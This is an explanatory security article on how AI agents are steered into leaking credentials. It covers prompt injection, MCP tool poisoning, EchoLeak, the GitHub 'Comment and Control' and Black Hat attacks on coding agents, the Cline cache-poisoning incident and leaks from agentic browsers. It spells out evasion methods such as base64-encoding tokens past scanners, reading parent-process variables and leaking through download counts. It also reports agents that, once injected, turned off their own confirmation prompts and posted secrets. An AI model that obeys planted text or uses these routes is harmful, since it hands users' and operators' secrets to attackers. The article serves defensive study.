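# Prompt injection, malicious MCP servers and confused agents: how AI agents are made to leak credentials

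## How an agent holds credentials and how it can be steered

An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so its output can trigger actions such as reading a file, querying a database or sending a request over the network. Many of these actions need a credential, which is a secret that grants access. Examples include a password, an API key (a string that identifies one program to another), an access token and an SSH key (used to log in to a remote machine). People connect agents to their mail, their source code and their employers' records, and each connection gives the agent access to another credential. If the agent can also send data, it may send one of those secrets to someone who has no right to it, which security researchers call exfiltration.

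### The loop

The language model at the centre of an agent only takes in and produces text. An ordinary program wrapped around it does the rest. The program first combines the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), a list of the available tools with a description of each, and the user's request into one long text, which it passes to the model. The model continues the text with either an answer for the user or a tool call, which gives the name of a tool and its inputs in a fixed format that the program can recognise. If it is a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the text, and passes the whole text to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model writes an answer. *Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Ammanaghatta Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as observing, deciding and executing.

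A web page or email that a tool fetches enters the same stream of text as the operator's and user's instructions. The program around the model puts markers between the parts, and developers train models to give tool results less weight than the operator's instructions. But nothing in the loop itself stops the model from following an instruction that appears in a tool result. The permissions belong to the surrounding program. When a developer starts a coding agent from a terminal, its commands run under the developer's account, so the agent can open any file the developer can unless someone has set up a restriction.

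Some agents also keep notes between sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a document the agent reads during a routine web search can alter these notes and change what the agent does in an unrelated session weeks later.

### One tool call through MCP

Connecting tools to an application used to require custom code for each application. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that replaces this custom code, and much of what happens in the 2025 and 2026 cases below involves it. MCP has three parts, called hosts, servers and clients. The host is the application the user sees, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code, and it contains the loop described above. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data, and it may run on the user's machine or on someone else's. The host creates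 a client for each server, a small component that maintains the connection to it.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a call to a weather service. The client first requests the server's list of tools, and the server returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it accepts. The host merges the lists from all connected servers into one registry and gives it to the model. When the user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model writes a call to the tool `weather_current` with the location "San Francisco" and the units "imperial". The host intercepts the call and routes it to the right server, which returns a line of text reporting 68°F, partly cloudy skies, light winds from the west and 65% humidity. The host adds that line to the conversation, and the model writes its answer.

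Even in this harmless exchange, the model has twice received text written by the server's author, first as the tool's description and then as the result. Hiding instructions to the model in the description is called tool poisoning. The server has also received data from the model. The input to a weather service is a city, but the model writes that input and can copy into the field anything that fits.

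Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) says that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the full history stays with the host. This limits what a server can fetch for itself, but it does much less to limit what the model may send to a server, because the model sees the results from every server and writes the inputs for all of them. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) recommends that the application let the user see those inputs before a call goes out, as a guard against "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", and that a human always be able to refuse a call. An application can follow the protocol without adopting either recommendation.

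### Where the credentials sit, and the ways out

A local MCP server usually gets its credential from an environment variable, a named value that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. The authorization rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) direct local servers to use this method. For example, under the setup instructions for Sentry, a service that collects software error reports, someone who runs a private installation creates a token and can place it in a variable named `SENTRY_ACCESS_TOKEN`. The token needs six permissions, three of which allow writing as well as reading. An agent that can run commands in the same environment can print the variable. If the user has put the token in a configuration file instead, an agent that can read files can read it there, along with any SSH keys in the home folder.

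With Sentry's remote server, the user instead logs in through OAuth, where a person approves access in the browser and the application receives a token. The model doesn't need to see the token, which protects the token's text, but the agent can still make every request the token permits. Similarly, a browser agent working inside the user's logged-in sessions may never see a password, but it can still open the mailbox where password-reset links arrive. People also paste keys into emails, tickets and chats, so credentials are stored in ordinary content too.

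An agent can leak data through the tools it uses to send things, such as email, web requests and comments on a public page. It can also leak data through the chat window. To show an image, the window requests it from a web address. If that address has data written into it, whoever runs the server receives the data with the request. Links can carry data in the same way, but someone has to click them. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. An attacker's email led Copilot to search the victim's inbox and put what it found into a link, in invisible characters. A researcher found the flaw in February 2024, and Microsoft fixed it that July. Amazon dealt with a related weakness in its Q for Business assistant by no longer displaying links.

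Sometimes the stolen data never passes through the victim's computer. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes ShadowLeak, a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature that affected users who had connected it to Gmail. An email with visually hidden instructions could make the agent look for sensitive messages and open a URL containing their contents. The request came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its own machines and browsers might not have detected it. Researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it in early August, and there is no sign that anyone used it against real victims.

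### Prompt injection from 2022 to EchoLeak

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. The problem got its name in September 2022, after Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, was asked to translate a passage into French. The passage contained an instruction to do something else, and the model followed it, even when the request warned that the passage might contain such tricks.

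A day later, Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, by analogy with SQL injection. In SQL injection, someone types database commands into a field such as the username box of a web form. A poorly written program pastes that text into a longer command, and the database runs all of it. The fix is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, but noted that one OpenAI model already took its instruction and its input in separate fields and was still vulnerable. By April 2023, Willison had added that such a separation looked "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the current architecture.

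In Goodside's examples, the person typing was the attacker. This is direct prompt injection, and it is of limited use to an attacker who can only talk to their own chatbot. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes attacks that place instructions in material the model retrieves while working for someone else, which it calls indirect prompt injection. When a user opened a web page with Microsoft's Bing Chat in the browser's sidebar, text on the page that was invisible to the user could take over the model's behaviour. The instructions could also arrive in code that a programmer imports, an email sent to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or a snippet that the victim copies from a website and pastes into the chat. The paper compares this to running a stranger's program, because once a model treats retrieved text as possible instructions, reading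 an untrusted page is a little like executing it. It also sketches a possible attack on an assistant that reads email, has access to personal data and can send messages.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, came close to that sketch two years later. Researchers at Aim Security, which sells protection for AI systems, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack. The attacker had no account in the victim's organisation and no way to query Copilot, and needed only to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents, and the email's instructions led it to put sensitive details into the address of an image. The employee's application then loaded the image automatically.

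Microsoft had barriers against this, and each worked as built against the attack its designers expected. A classifier checked for injected instructions, but the researchers had written the email as a normal request to its human reader. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved domains, but one of those belonged to a Microsoft service that would forward a request to any address.

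Microsoft scored the EchoLeak flaw 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both ratings assume that the victim does nothing. The victim doesn't have to click on anything, but the attack doesn't run until they ask Copilot a question. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data out of a production system. That description is generous, because the attack was a laboratory demonstration, and given the Copilot flaw of February 2024, the claim to be first depends on the attack needing no click. Microsoft deployed its fix in May 2025, before the public disclosure on 11 June. Microsoft knew of no attack on customers, and no data loss has been reported.

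### Hardy's compiler

In EchoLeak, an outsider with no access to any file used an employee's access. This kind of failure is much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory named SYSX. A customer who ran it could name a file to receive optional debugging output. The staff also had the compiler write statistics on how customers used the programming language to a file in SYSX, so they gave it a "home files license", which let it write to files in its own directory. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. One customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and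 the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy's account shows how hard it is to say what was broken. The code that wrote debugging output to the file the customer named did what it should. The compiler could have refused files in other directories, but customers had good reasons to name them. It could have refused anything in SYSX, but someone with proper access might want output there, and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmers wrote that code. It could have refused the billing file by name, but then it would need an update whenever a new sensitive file appeared. The licence to write in SYSX was reasonable too, since there would be no statistics without it. The code had been correct until someone added that licence.

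A licence for the statistics file alone would have protected the billing records, but Hardy points out that a customer could still have named the statistics file as the debugging file and wiped it. The problem is that the compiler got some of its authority from the customer who ran it and some from the licence, and in Hardy's words, "It has no way to keep them apart." The licence was meant for writing statistics and the customer's permissions for writing debugging output, but the compiler could not specify to the operating system which to use, so the system simply checked whether any of the compiler's permissions would do.

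A confused deputy is a program that holds authority and ends up using it for someone who lacks that authority. This can happen when the program has ambient authority, which is access that applies to everything it does, without anyone naming or checking it for each request. Hardy's paper does not use the term "ambient authority", but a University of Texas lecture on the case, *Confused Deputy*, applies it to the compiler. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. The customer would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file, but could not pass one for the billing file because the customer would not have one.

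Kashyap and colleagues see the same pattern in indirect prompt injection. An agent may be even harder to protect than the compiler, because one model produces every request from one stream of text. Hardy's compiler had separate lines of code for statistics and for debugging, so a programmer could have marked which authority each should use.

Quarkslab, a security company that sells audits, built a small medical assistant as a demonstration, with a tool that fetched a patient's history by number. A tester logged in as patient 1 asked for another patient's record and got it. A stricter system prompt stopped the plain request, but it failed when the tester gave the assistant a web page with a hidden note asking for patient 2's record. Quarkslab then changed the tool to compare the requested number with the logged-in account, and the injection failed even with the original, weaker prompt.

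This shows convincingly that the flaw was in the tool's authorization, but checking the user's rights would not prevent every leak. The check was enough for Patient 1, who had no right to the other record. It would have passed in EchoLeak, because the employee was entitled to read the internal documents. Nik Kale, an engineer writing in SC Media's *After the identity fix*, makes the point with an agent that a user asks to summarise a PDF and that ends up changing a customer's email address and triggering a password reset. Every credential is valid and every call passes, although nobody asked for the email change or the reset.

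### What the attacker can touch

The things to protect are the credentials and whatever they give access to. For attacks that use planted text, Kashyap and colleagues describe an attacker who controls some content that the agent will read during its task, such as a web page, a file in a code repository, a search result or even a file name. The attacker does not control the user's request or the system prompt, and need not know what the task is. If the agent can run commands, an attacker whose injection succeeds can do anything the agent's account can do, which may include removing safeguards. In one flaw in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, planted instructions led the agent to edit a settings file so that it stopped asking for confirmation, and then to run a command the attacker chose.

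Data can leak in this way only when an agent has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a means of communicating with the outside. Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) apply this to their own standard in a post on tool annotations. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, so the risk is "a property of the session, not of any single server". Whether a tool that searches email is safe depends on what else the agent can do.

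Planted text is only one of four ways an agent can give up a secret. A malicious tool puts the attacker in a stronger position, because the user has installed it and the host treats it as one of the agent's tools. The tool's author writes the description and results that the model reads, and receives whatever the model sends to the tool. The tool can also copy the data that passes through it without steering the model. A legitimate server can misuse authority by accident. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a server can become a confused deputy if it accepts tokens issued for another service and forwards them unchanged.

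An attacker who has taken over a user's computer or account can instruct the agent directly, without injecting anything. The agent receives these instructions through the proper channel and carries them out with the proper permissions. The last category is malfunction, where no attacker is involved and the agent copies a secret into a public place while doing legitimate work. The categories overlap somewhat, since a poisoned tool description is also planted text. It helps to sort cases by what the attacker needed beforehand: somewhere to plant text, a place among the agent's tools, the user's own access, or nothing.

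### A summary that sends out a key

In an invented example, a developer at a small firm that sells scheduling software uses an agent with three tools. One reads support tickets, one reads files in the project folder, and one replies to a ticket by emailing the customer who opened it. The developer asks the agent for a summary of ticket 318.

The model calls the ticket tool, and the ticket's text enters the stream. The ticket starts with a complaint that calendar imports fail, followed by a paragraph the customer wrote to read like a note on support procedure, which says that replies about imports should include the service's current connection settings. The model's next output is a call to read the settings file, a routine step for a developer's agent. The host runs the call under the developer's account. The file contains the API key for the firm's storage service, so the key enters the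 stream too. The model then calls the reply tool with a courteous sentence and the contents of the file. The support system accepts the firm's token and sends the email. Finally, the model writes in its summary that imports fail for large calendars and that the customer has had a reply.

The operating system checked whether the developer's account could read the settings, and the support system checked whether the token could send replies. Both checks passed, but neither system could detect that the developer had asked only for a summary. As with the compiler, the request authorized the agent only to read and describe one ticket, but the agent's standing access also let it read the settings and send replies.

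Small differences would have changed the result. Without the reply tool in that session, the key might have appeared in the summary, where someone already entitled to it would have seen it. If the settings file had held only a pointer to a separate store of secrets, the customer would have received the pointer. A confirmation prompt showing the full reply would have let the developer catch the key, assuming the developer read that far. The model might also have ignored the paragraph, as models often do, and the attacker would have lost only the time spent writing the ticket.

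## GitHub comments that made coding agents give up keys

The invented ticket has a close counterpart on GitHub, the website where many programmers keep and discuss their source code. GitHub stores a project's files in a repository. If the repository is public, anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue, which is a bug report or request with a title and a description, and comment on other people's issues. They can also copy the repository into their own account (a fork), change the copy, and open a pull request, which asks the project to accept the change and also has a title, a description and comments. Maintainers have to deal with all this text, and some now have an AI agent read it first.

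### Keys on the runner

GitHub Actions is a service that runs jobs for a repository automatically. The maintainers write a workflow, a file that names an event, such as the opening of an issue, and lists the steps to run when it occurs. A temporary machine called a runner carries out the steps and then disappears. Projects used workflows to test code and publish releases long before they had agents. To add an agent, the maintainers include a step that starts one, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or Google's Gemini CLI, and gives it a prompt, which usually contains text from the new issue or pull request.

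Many steps need credentials. Maintainers store these in the repository's settings as "secrets", which visitors cannot see, and the workflow passes the ones it needs to the runner, often as environment variables. A workflow with an agent generally needs an API key for the company that runs the model. GitHub also issues a temporary token for each job, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, and the workflow's settings determine whether it can only read the repository or can also post comments and change code. Upwind, which sells cloud security, says in its *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* that runners often also hold credentials for publishing software and deploying it to cloud services. A thief could use a model key to run up charges on the owner's account, or a publishing credential to change the software that other people install.

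This attack is easier than EchoLeak because a workflow can start as soon as a stranger opens an issue, without waiting for an employee to ask a question. Nobody is at the runner to approve each tool call either, so the maintainers or the agent's developer must decide in advance which tools the agent may use.

### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published attacks on three agents that work this way. Guan found the first alone and tested the others with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) is a play on "command and control", the channel through which an attacker directs hijacked machines. Attackers normally have to run a server for this, but Guan needed only GitHub, posting the instructions as a title or a comment and receiving the keys as another comment or a file.

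The first target was Claude Code Security Review, an Anthropic tool that checks pull requests for security flaws. The tool copied the pull request's title into the model's prompt, started Claude without restricting its tools, and let Claude inherit every environment variable on the runner. Guan opened a pull request in a demonstration repository, with a title written to break out of its place in the prompt and give Claude new instructions. Claude ran a command that listed the programs on the machine and their environment variables, and reported the output as a security finding. The tool then posted the report, including the Anthropic API key and the GitHub token, as a comment on the pull request. The same output went into the job's log, which few people read.

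Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid Guan $100. It replied that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". It added security advice to the documentation and blocked the command Guan used to list programs. Guan compares this to whack-a-mole, because a different command can read the same variables from the system's files.

Google's Gemini CLI Action reads issues and their comments. The researchers opened an issue with instructions in its title, then added comments that pressed the agent further. Gemini CLI posted its API key in a public comment. Google accepted the report and paid $1,337. Guan does not describe a specific fix.

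Copilot Agent, GitHub's own coding agent, starts only when someone assigns it an issue, then writes code by itself and opens a pull request. An outsider therefore needed a maintainer to assign the issue, and Guan got that help by hiding the instructions in an HTML comment, a note in the page's code that browsers do not display. A maintainer reading the issue saw only a harmless-looking request to debug something, while Copilot received the whole text.

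GitHub had put three protections around Copilot that did not depend on the model's judgement, and Guan got past all of them:

- GitHub removed sensitive variables from the environment of any command that Copilot ran. The main program and its MCP server kept their own copies, though, and a command could inspect those processes.
- Before Copilot's changes left the runner, GitHub scanned them for text in the format of its tokens. The hidden instructions had Copilot save the data in base64, an encoding that turns any data into a string of ordinary characters, and the scanner did not recognise the tokens in that form.
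- A firewall restricted which sites the runner could contact. GitHub had to be one of them, because Copilot delivers its work there.

Copilot added a 158-kilobyte file to a pull request, and Guan downloaded and decoded it. The file held four credentials, including a GitHub token and a token for Copilot's own service.

GitHub first closed the report, saying that the problem was a known issue and that it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with the product's own filtering code, which showed that GitHub had meant to keep these variables away from the agent's commands. GitHub reopened the report and paid $500. It called the exposure an "architectural limitation" and said it was exploring ways to restrict it. GitHub's documentation now describes a filter that removes HTML comments before Copilot receives an issue, though the reply that Guan quotes does not mention it. The filter stops attackers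 from hiding instructions in HTML comments, but they could still put instructions in visible text and hope that the maintainer skims it.

Lyons (2026) reported in *Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* that none of the three companies published an advisory or assigned a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws. Many security teams learn from such entries that they need to update. A workflow can also be pinned to one version of a tool, so that it keeps using that version after a newer one comes out. Guan told Lyons that some users were still pinned to a vulnerable version.

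Guan calls this the first public demonstration of one injection pattern across three major vendors' agents. Aikido, which sells security tools for developers, had already described the pattern publicly, warning about workflows that insert strangers' text into the prompts of Gemini CLI, Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. Guan's most useful addition is the Copilot case, because it shows how protections outside the model can fail when each covers only one way of reading the secret or one format for it.

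### Why the rule about forks did not help

GitHub already had a rule to stop strangers from obtaining secrets through pull requests. By default, when a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub runs the workflow without the repository's secrets. The rule guards against malicious code, because workflows often run the proposed code to test it, and a stranger could otherwise submit a "test" that printed every secret on the runner.

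The rule does not apply to issues or to comments on them. An issue contains no code for the workflow to test, so a workflow that only labeled issues could hold a secret fairly safely, as long as the workflow's author handled the issue text carefully. If the workflow includes an agent that can run commands, the issue text can cause the agent to run them. The Gemini attack worked this way. In the Copilot attack, the text also came from an outsider's issue, but a maintainer started the job.

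The rule limits the attack on Claude Code Security Review. Under the default settings, an outsider's pull request would start the workflow without an API key, so there would be nothing to steal and no way to call the model. The attacker would have to be someone who can already add branches to the repository. But maintainers often want an agent to review outsiders' contributions in particular, which gives them a reason to change the settings. One way is to use the `pull_request_target` trigger, which makes secrets available even when the pull request comes from a fork. Guan says that repositories with such settings exist but doesn't estimate how many.

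### Attacks on the vendors' own repositories

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security, a company that builds AI agents for security testing, presented attacks on agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Meged wanted to rule out the possibility that such attacks worked only because maintainers had chosen risky settings. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) reports that Meged tested each agent against its vendor's own repository, using the default configuration. Novee has a commercial interest in such findings, but all three vendors changed their products or workflows in response.

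The Anthropic case took three rounds, according to *Elad Meged (Novee Security)*, Arent's notes on the talk. Claude Code's GitHub Action starts work when someone mentions it in an issue. Anthropic had approved a few commands in advance, including some for git, the program that records changes to code. Each command went through 23 checks for the usual ways of hiding a second command inside it. Meged found an ordinary git option that takes the name of a program to run. The checks treated the name as harmless text, so git ran the program and Meged could take every secret in the workflow.

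Anthropic responded by removing general access to the command line. Claude Code still ran a list of more than 40 read-only commands without asking, and a second list was supposed to confine them to the project folder. The second list omitted some of these commands, so Meged could use one of them to read files elsewhere on the runner, including the file that exposes environment variables. Anthropic at first replied that this was outside its threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to withstand. Meged then got the secrets out through a feature that copied tool results into the job's summary page, and Anthropic closed that route.

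For the third round, Meged used Claude Code's tool for fetching web pages, which could contact about 98 approved sites without asking permission. One was Hugging Face, where anyone can publish an AI model and see its download count. Meged set up a separate entry for each character a secret might contain and had the agent request the entries that matched the secret's characters. The download counts then revealed the secret one character at a time. An approved site can therefore leak secrets if it publicly records visits. Anthropic made its three fixes over about three months. It also assigned the flaws a CVE, according to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*.

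Google was using Gemini CLI to sort every new issue in the tool's own GitHub repository, which has more than 100,000 stars. The agent ran in a mode that approved every tool call. Google had removed the secrets from the environment of the process that ran commands, but that process could read them from its parent, much as in the Copilot attack. A list of permitted commands should have prevented this, but the program checked the list only when it registered a tool, so the list did not restrict what ran later. Arent notes that the attack gave Meged write access to the repository as well as its secrets. Google rated the flaw 10 out of 10 and changed what Gemini CLI trusts when it runs unattended, even though the change could break existing workflows.

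OpenAI's workflow for finding duplicate issues had more safeguards. One run of its Codex agent read the stranger's issue and classified it, an ordinary program checked the classification, and a second Codex run, which held a GitHub token, applied the label. But both runs used the same folder. The attacker's text could make the first run write an AGENTS.md file, which Codex treats as standing instructions, and the second run would then follow it. The check did not catch this because the classification itself was fine. OpenAI then split the work into two jobs with separate copies of the repository, made the sandbox read-only and protected the instruction file.

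GMO Flatt Security also found that one mode of Anthropic's action did not check whether a human user's account had triggered it, which gave outsiders another way to start the agent. Microsoft (2026) reported in June that the action could expose a workflow's secrets when it processed untrusted GitHub content.

Meged's attacks all depended on a model following a stranger's text, but the vendors' main fixes changed the program around the model. Anyone who installs one of these agents also gets that program's assumptions about which commands, sites and files are safe. Underhill warns that organisations with similar workflows may therefore be exposed in the same way, and that OpenAI's fix to its own workflow does not protect them.

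### How Cline's triage agent exposed its release pipeline

The attacks described so far were all demonstrations by researchers, but in early 2026 someone stole and used a credential from Cline, an open-source coding agent with several million installations.

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that had Claude examine and answer each new GitHub issue. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that anyone with a GitHub account could start the workflow by opening an issue, that the prompt included the issue's title, and that Claude could run commands, edit files and use the web. The maintainers had been more careful with credentials. The job's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but not change code, and the only other secret was an Anthropic API key. The credentials for publishing Cline were in other workflows.

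Adnan Khan, a security researcher, worked out an attack that began with an issue title. The title was written to look like a technical note and told Claude to install a helper package before continuing. The package's address appeared to belong to Cline but led to a commit in an attacker's fork. Packages can include a script that runs during installation, so Claude would have no chance to inspect it first. The attacker could then run any program on the runner.

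The next step used a cache, where workflows save downloaded packages for later jobs to reuse. Cline's triage workflow shared its cache with the workflow that published a test version of Cline every night. A job cannot overwrite an existing entry, but GitHub deletes the least recently used entries when a repository's cache exceeds 10 gigabytes. Since November 2025 it has done so immediately instead of once a day. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, wait for GitHub to delete the genuine entries, and save altered files under the same names. The nightly workflow would load and run those files at about 2 a.m. UTC, with the publishing credentials present.

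Anyone who stole the credentials for nightly releases could also publish to Cline's ordinary users. The two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension issue tokens to a publisher, and the same publisher released both the nightly and the regular extension. On npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for nightly and regular releases of its command-line program.

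Khan tested only the first part of this chain. Claude installed the test package on every attempt in a copy of the repository, running with Khan's own API key. Khan did not poison Cline's cache or take its publishing tokens. Khan inferred the later steps from the workflow files and from earlier work on caches, including Cacheract, an open-source tool Khan had written to demonstrate such attacks.

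The agent in this chain never had access to the publishing credentials. It ran in a triage job with narrow permissions, but that job could replace files in a shared cache that a later job with broader permissions used. Restricting the triage job's token was sensible, and it kept an attacker from changing Cline's code directly, but it didn't protect the cache.

### The stolen token

Khan reported the flaw privately on 1 January 2026 and tried to reach Cline three more times over the following weeks. Cline did not act on the report. Khan published it on 9 February, and Cline removed the triage workflow within 30 minutes.

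By then, someone else had tried the attack. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) reconstructs the events from public GitHub records. Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, used an AI system named Raptor in the investigation. On 28 January, an account called glthub-actions, a near-copy of GitHub's own name, forked Cline's repository. Twelve minutes later it opened issue 8904 with an injection in the title. After about five minutes it closed the issue and changed the title to "user error".

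Bargury found in *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* that the injection matched the text of Khan's test. Khan had made test commits in a public fork on 2 January, and the malicious issue appeared twelve days before Khan published the flaw. Enterprise Security Tech concluded that the attacker had probably found the test on GitHub and reused it. The dates and wording fit that conclusion but don't prove it. If it is right, an attacker learned the method from the test meant to support the private report while that report went unanswered.

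Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly workflows failed in an unusual way that Khan recognised as typical of Cacheract. Khan concluded that someone had probably poisoned the cache, perhaps with that tool. On 10 February, someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to hold working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two extension marketplaces. Khan passed the warning on. Cline answered the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials and that the old ones no longer worked.

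That was wrong for npm. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains that staff had deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active. They had checked an npm page that showed no active tokens for the organisation, but that page did not list the exposed token. On 17 February at 11:26 UTC, someone used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. Cline had told Khan a week earlier that production releases required a maintainer's approval, but that requirement applied to Cline's release workflow, and a person with the token could bypass it and publish directly to npm.

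The evidence for this sequence is good but incomplete. The malicious issue is on record, the failures that followed are consistent with a poisoned cache, and Cline confirmed that the publisher used a compromised token. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* noted that the exact method of theft had not been publicly confirmed. It is also unclear whether one person carried out the whole attack. Bargury's draft report, in *Claude Code transcript* (Bargury, 2026), leaves open whether glthub-actions published the altered package or someone else had obtained the stolen tokens.

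### What the altered package did

The attacker had added one line that installed OpenClaw whenever someone installed Cline 2.3.0. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source AI agent that can run commands and read files on its user's machine. The Cline program itself was identical to the previous version.

StepSecurity, which sells monitoring for software packages, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) explains that Cline had normally published through GitHub Actions, with a cryptographic record connecting each package to its source code. Version 2.3.0 came from a user account and had no such record. Cline released a clean version at 19:23 UTC and at about 19:30 marked the altered one as deprecated, so that anyone trying to install it would see a warning. The altered version had been available for about eight hours. Likhith estimates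 that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, which may overstate the number of victims because automated systems also download packages and one person may download the same package several times.

Cline and StepSecurity disagree about how dangerous this was. Cline calls the payload benign and says OpenClaw poses no security risk. Likhith calls OpenClaw a high-value implant because it can run in the background with access to passwords, SSH keys and the command line, and also points to a critical flaw in older versions. Both descriptions are slanted. An agent with that much access is a risk on a computer whose owner did not choose to install it. But the added line fetched the newest version of OpenClaw, which should have included the fix for that flaw, and Likhith reports no case in which the attacker took control of a machine through OpenClaw. Bargury, in a draft, rates the actual harm as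 minimal.

Cline reports that nobody accessed user data or altered its source code, and that it found no unauthorised versions of its editor extensions. It checked this by comparing its releases with the source code and its workflow records. The company had earlier been mistaken about its npm token, but this review was more thorough and covered each place where it publishes. Cline has since stopped using caches in workflows that handle publishing credentials. It also no longer keeps a long-lived npm token, so its workflow must prove its identity to npm for each release.

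## Web pages that made AI browsers copy out SSH credentials

Cline's maintainers could choose which credentials their triage job received, but people who put an agent in their own browser rarely make that choice, because the browser is already logged in to their email, bank and employer's systems. OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas and Perplexity's Comet are browsers built around an agent. Anthropic offers an extension that users add to an existing browser, first called Claude for Chrome and now Claude in Chrome.

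### Reading and acting as the user

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives their browser a cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to identify the user. It does this whether the person or an agent clicked the link. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* says the extension works "using your existing logins", so it can use internal dashboards and suppliers' portals that don't otherwise connect to Claude. These logins are a form of ambient authority, like the licence of Hardy's compiler, and the site cannot determine which task a request belongs to.

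An agent also reads more of a page than a person does. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, tested seven products at the University of Washington early that year. All seven could see pages as the logged-in user saw them, and all read text the user would have had to scroll to find. Atlas and Claude for Chrome also read parts of a page that the page's code hid from view. Both could read a password the user had typed into a field showing only dots, though Atlas did so only in Agent Mode, the setting in which it acts on pages by itself.

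Any of this text may contain instructions, and the agent may have the user's email open in the next tab. Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that Claude takes screenshots of the tabs it works in and cannot filter sensitive content out of them. It suggests using a separate browser profile that isn't logged in to sensitive accounts, which would limit what a successful attack could reach but also make the agent less useful.

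### The same-origin rule

Browsers enforce a same-origin policy, which the University of Washington dates to 1995, that stops a script on one site from reading a page from another. A malicious page open in one tab therefore cannot read the user's bank page in the next.

*Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a page's origin by three parts of its address: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name and the port number. Under the same-origin policy, a script may read a page's data only if all three match those of the page on which the script is running. Two pages of the same online shop usually pass this test, but the encrypted and unencrypted versions of a single page fail because their schemes differ.

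The same-origin rule restricts scripts, but a person can still copy an account number from one tab and paste it into another. An agent can do the same by reading the first page with the user's access, keeping the contents in its history, and typing them into the second page. The browser treats these as two ordinary actions, and the same-origin check never compares where the data came from with where it went. When the second page contains planted instructions, the data stays private only if the model doesn't follow them.

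Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated such a theft on Atlas in Agent Mode. They embedded a page from one site in a page from another, as websites do with advertisements, and had the agent copy text between the two. The copying worked in both directions, so a malicious advertisement could have taken text from the page around it. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet had enough access for the same attack, but their models refused the simple instructions the researchers tried. Those instructions were a weak test of injection because the user's own prompt told the agent to do what the page said. OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection.

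Wang and colleagues tested agents on imitation websites filled with invented personal data. The agent first did a task on a private page, such as an inbox or a bank account, and then an ordinary task on a second site where an attacker had planted instructions. The researchers counted a leak only if the agent wrote exactly the data the attacker wanted. They ran Atlas by hand, three times for each of 50 pairs of sites, and the results add up to 99 leaks in 150 runs. On imitations of Google Forms, where the attacker could control the whole form, Atlas leaked in 29 of 30 runs. On imitations of GitHub, where the attacker could only post content, it leaked in 12 of 30.

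Leaks also happened without an attacker. BrowserOS, an open-source browser with an agent, was asked to summarise a page and write the summary into a text box on that page. The page had content from another site embedded in it, and the agent copied that content into the box every time. The agent leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other and neither contained planted text.

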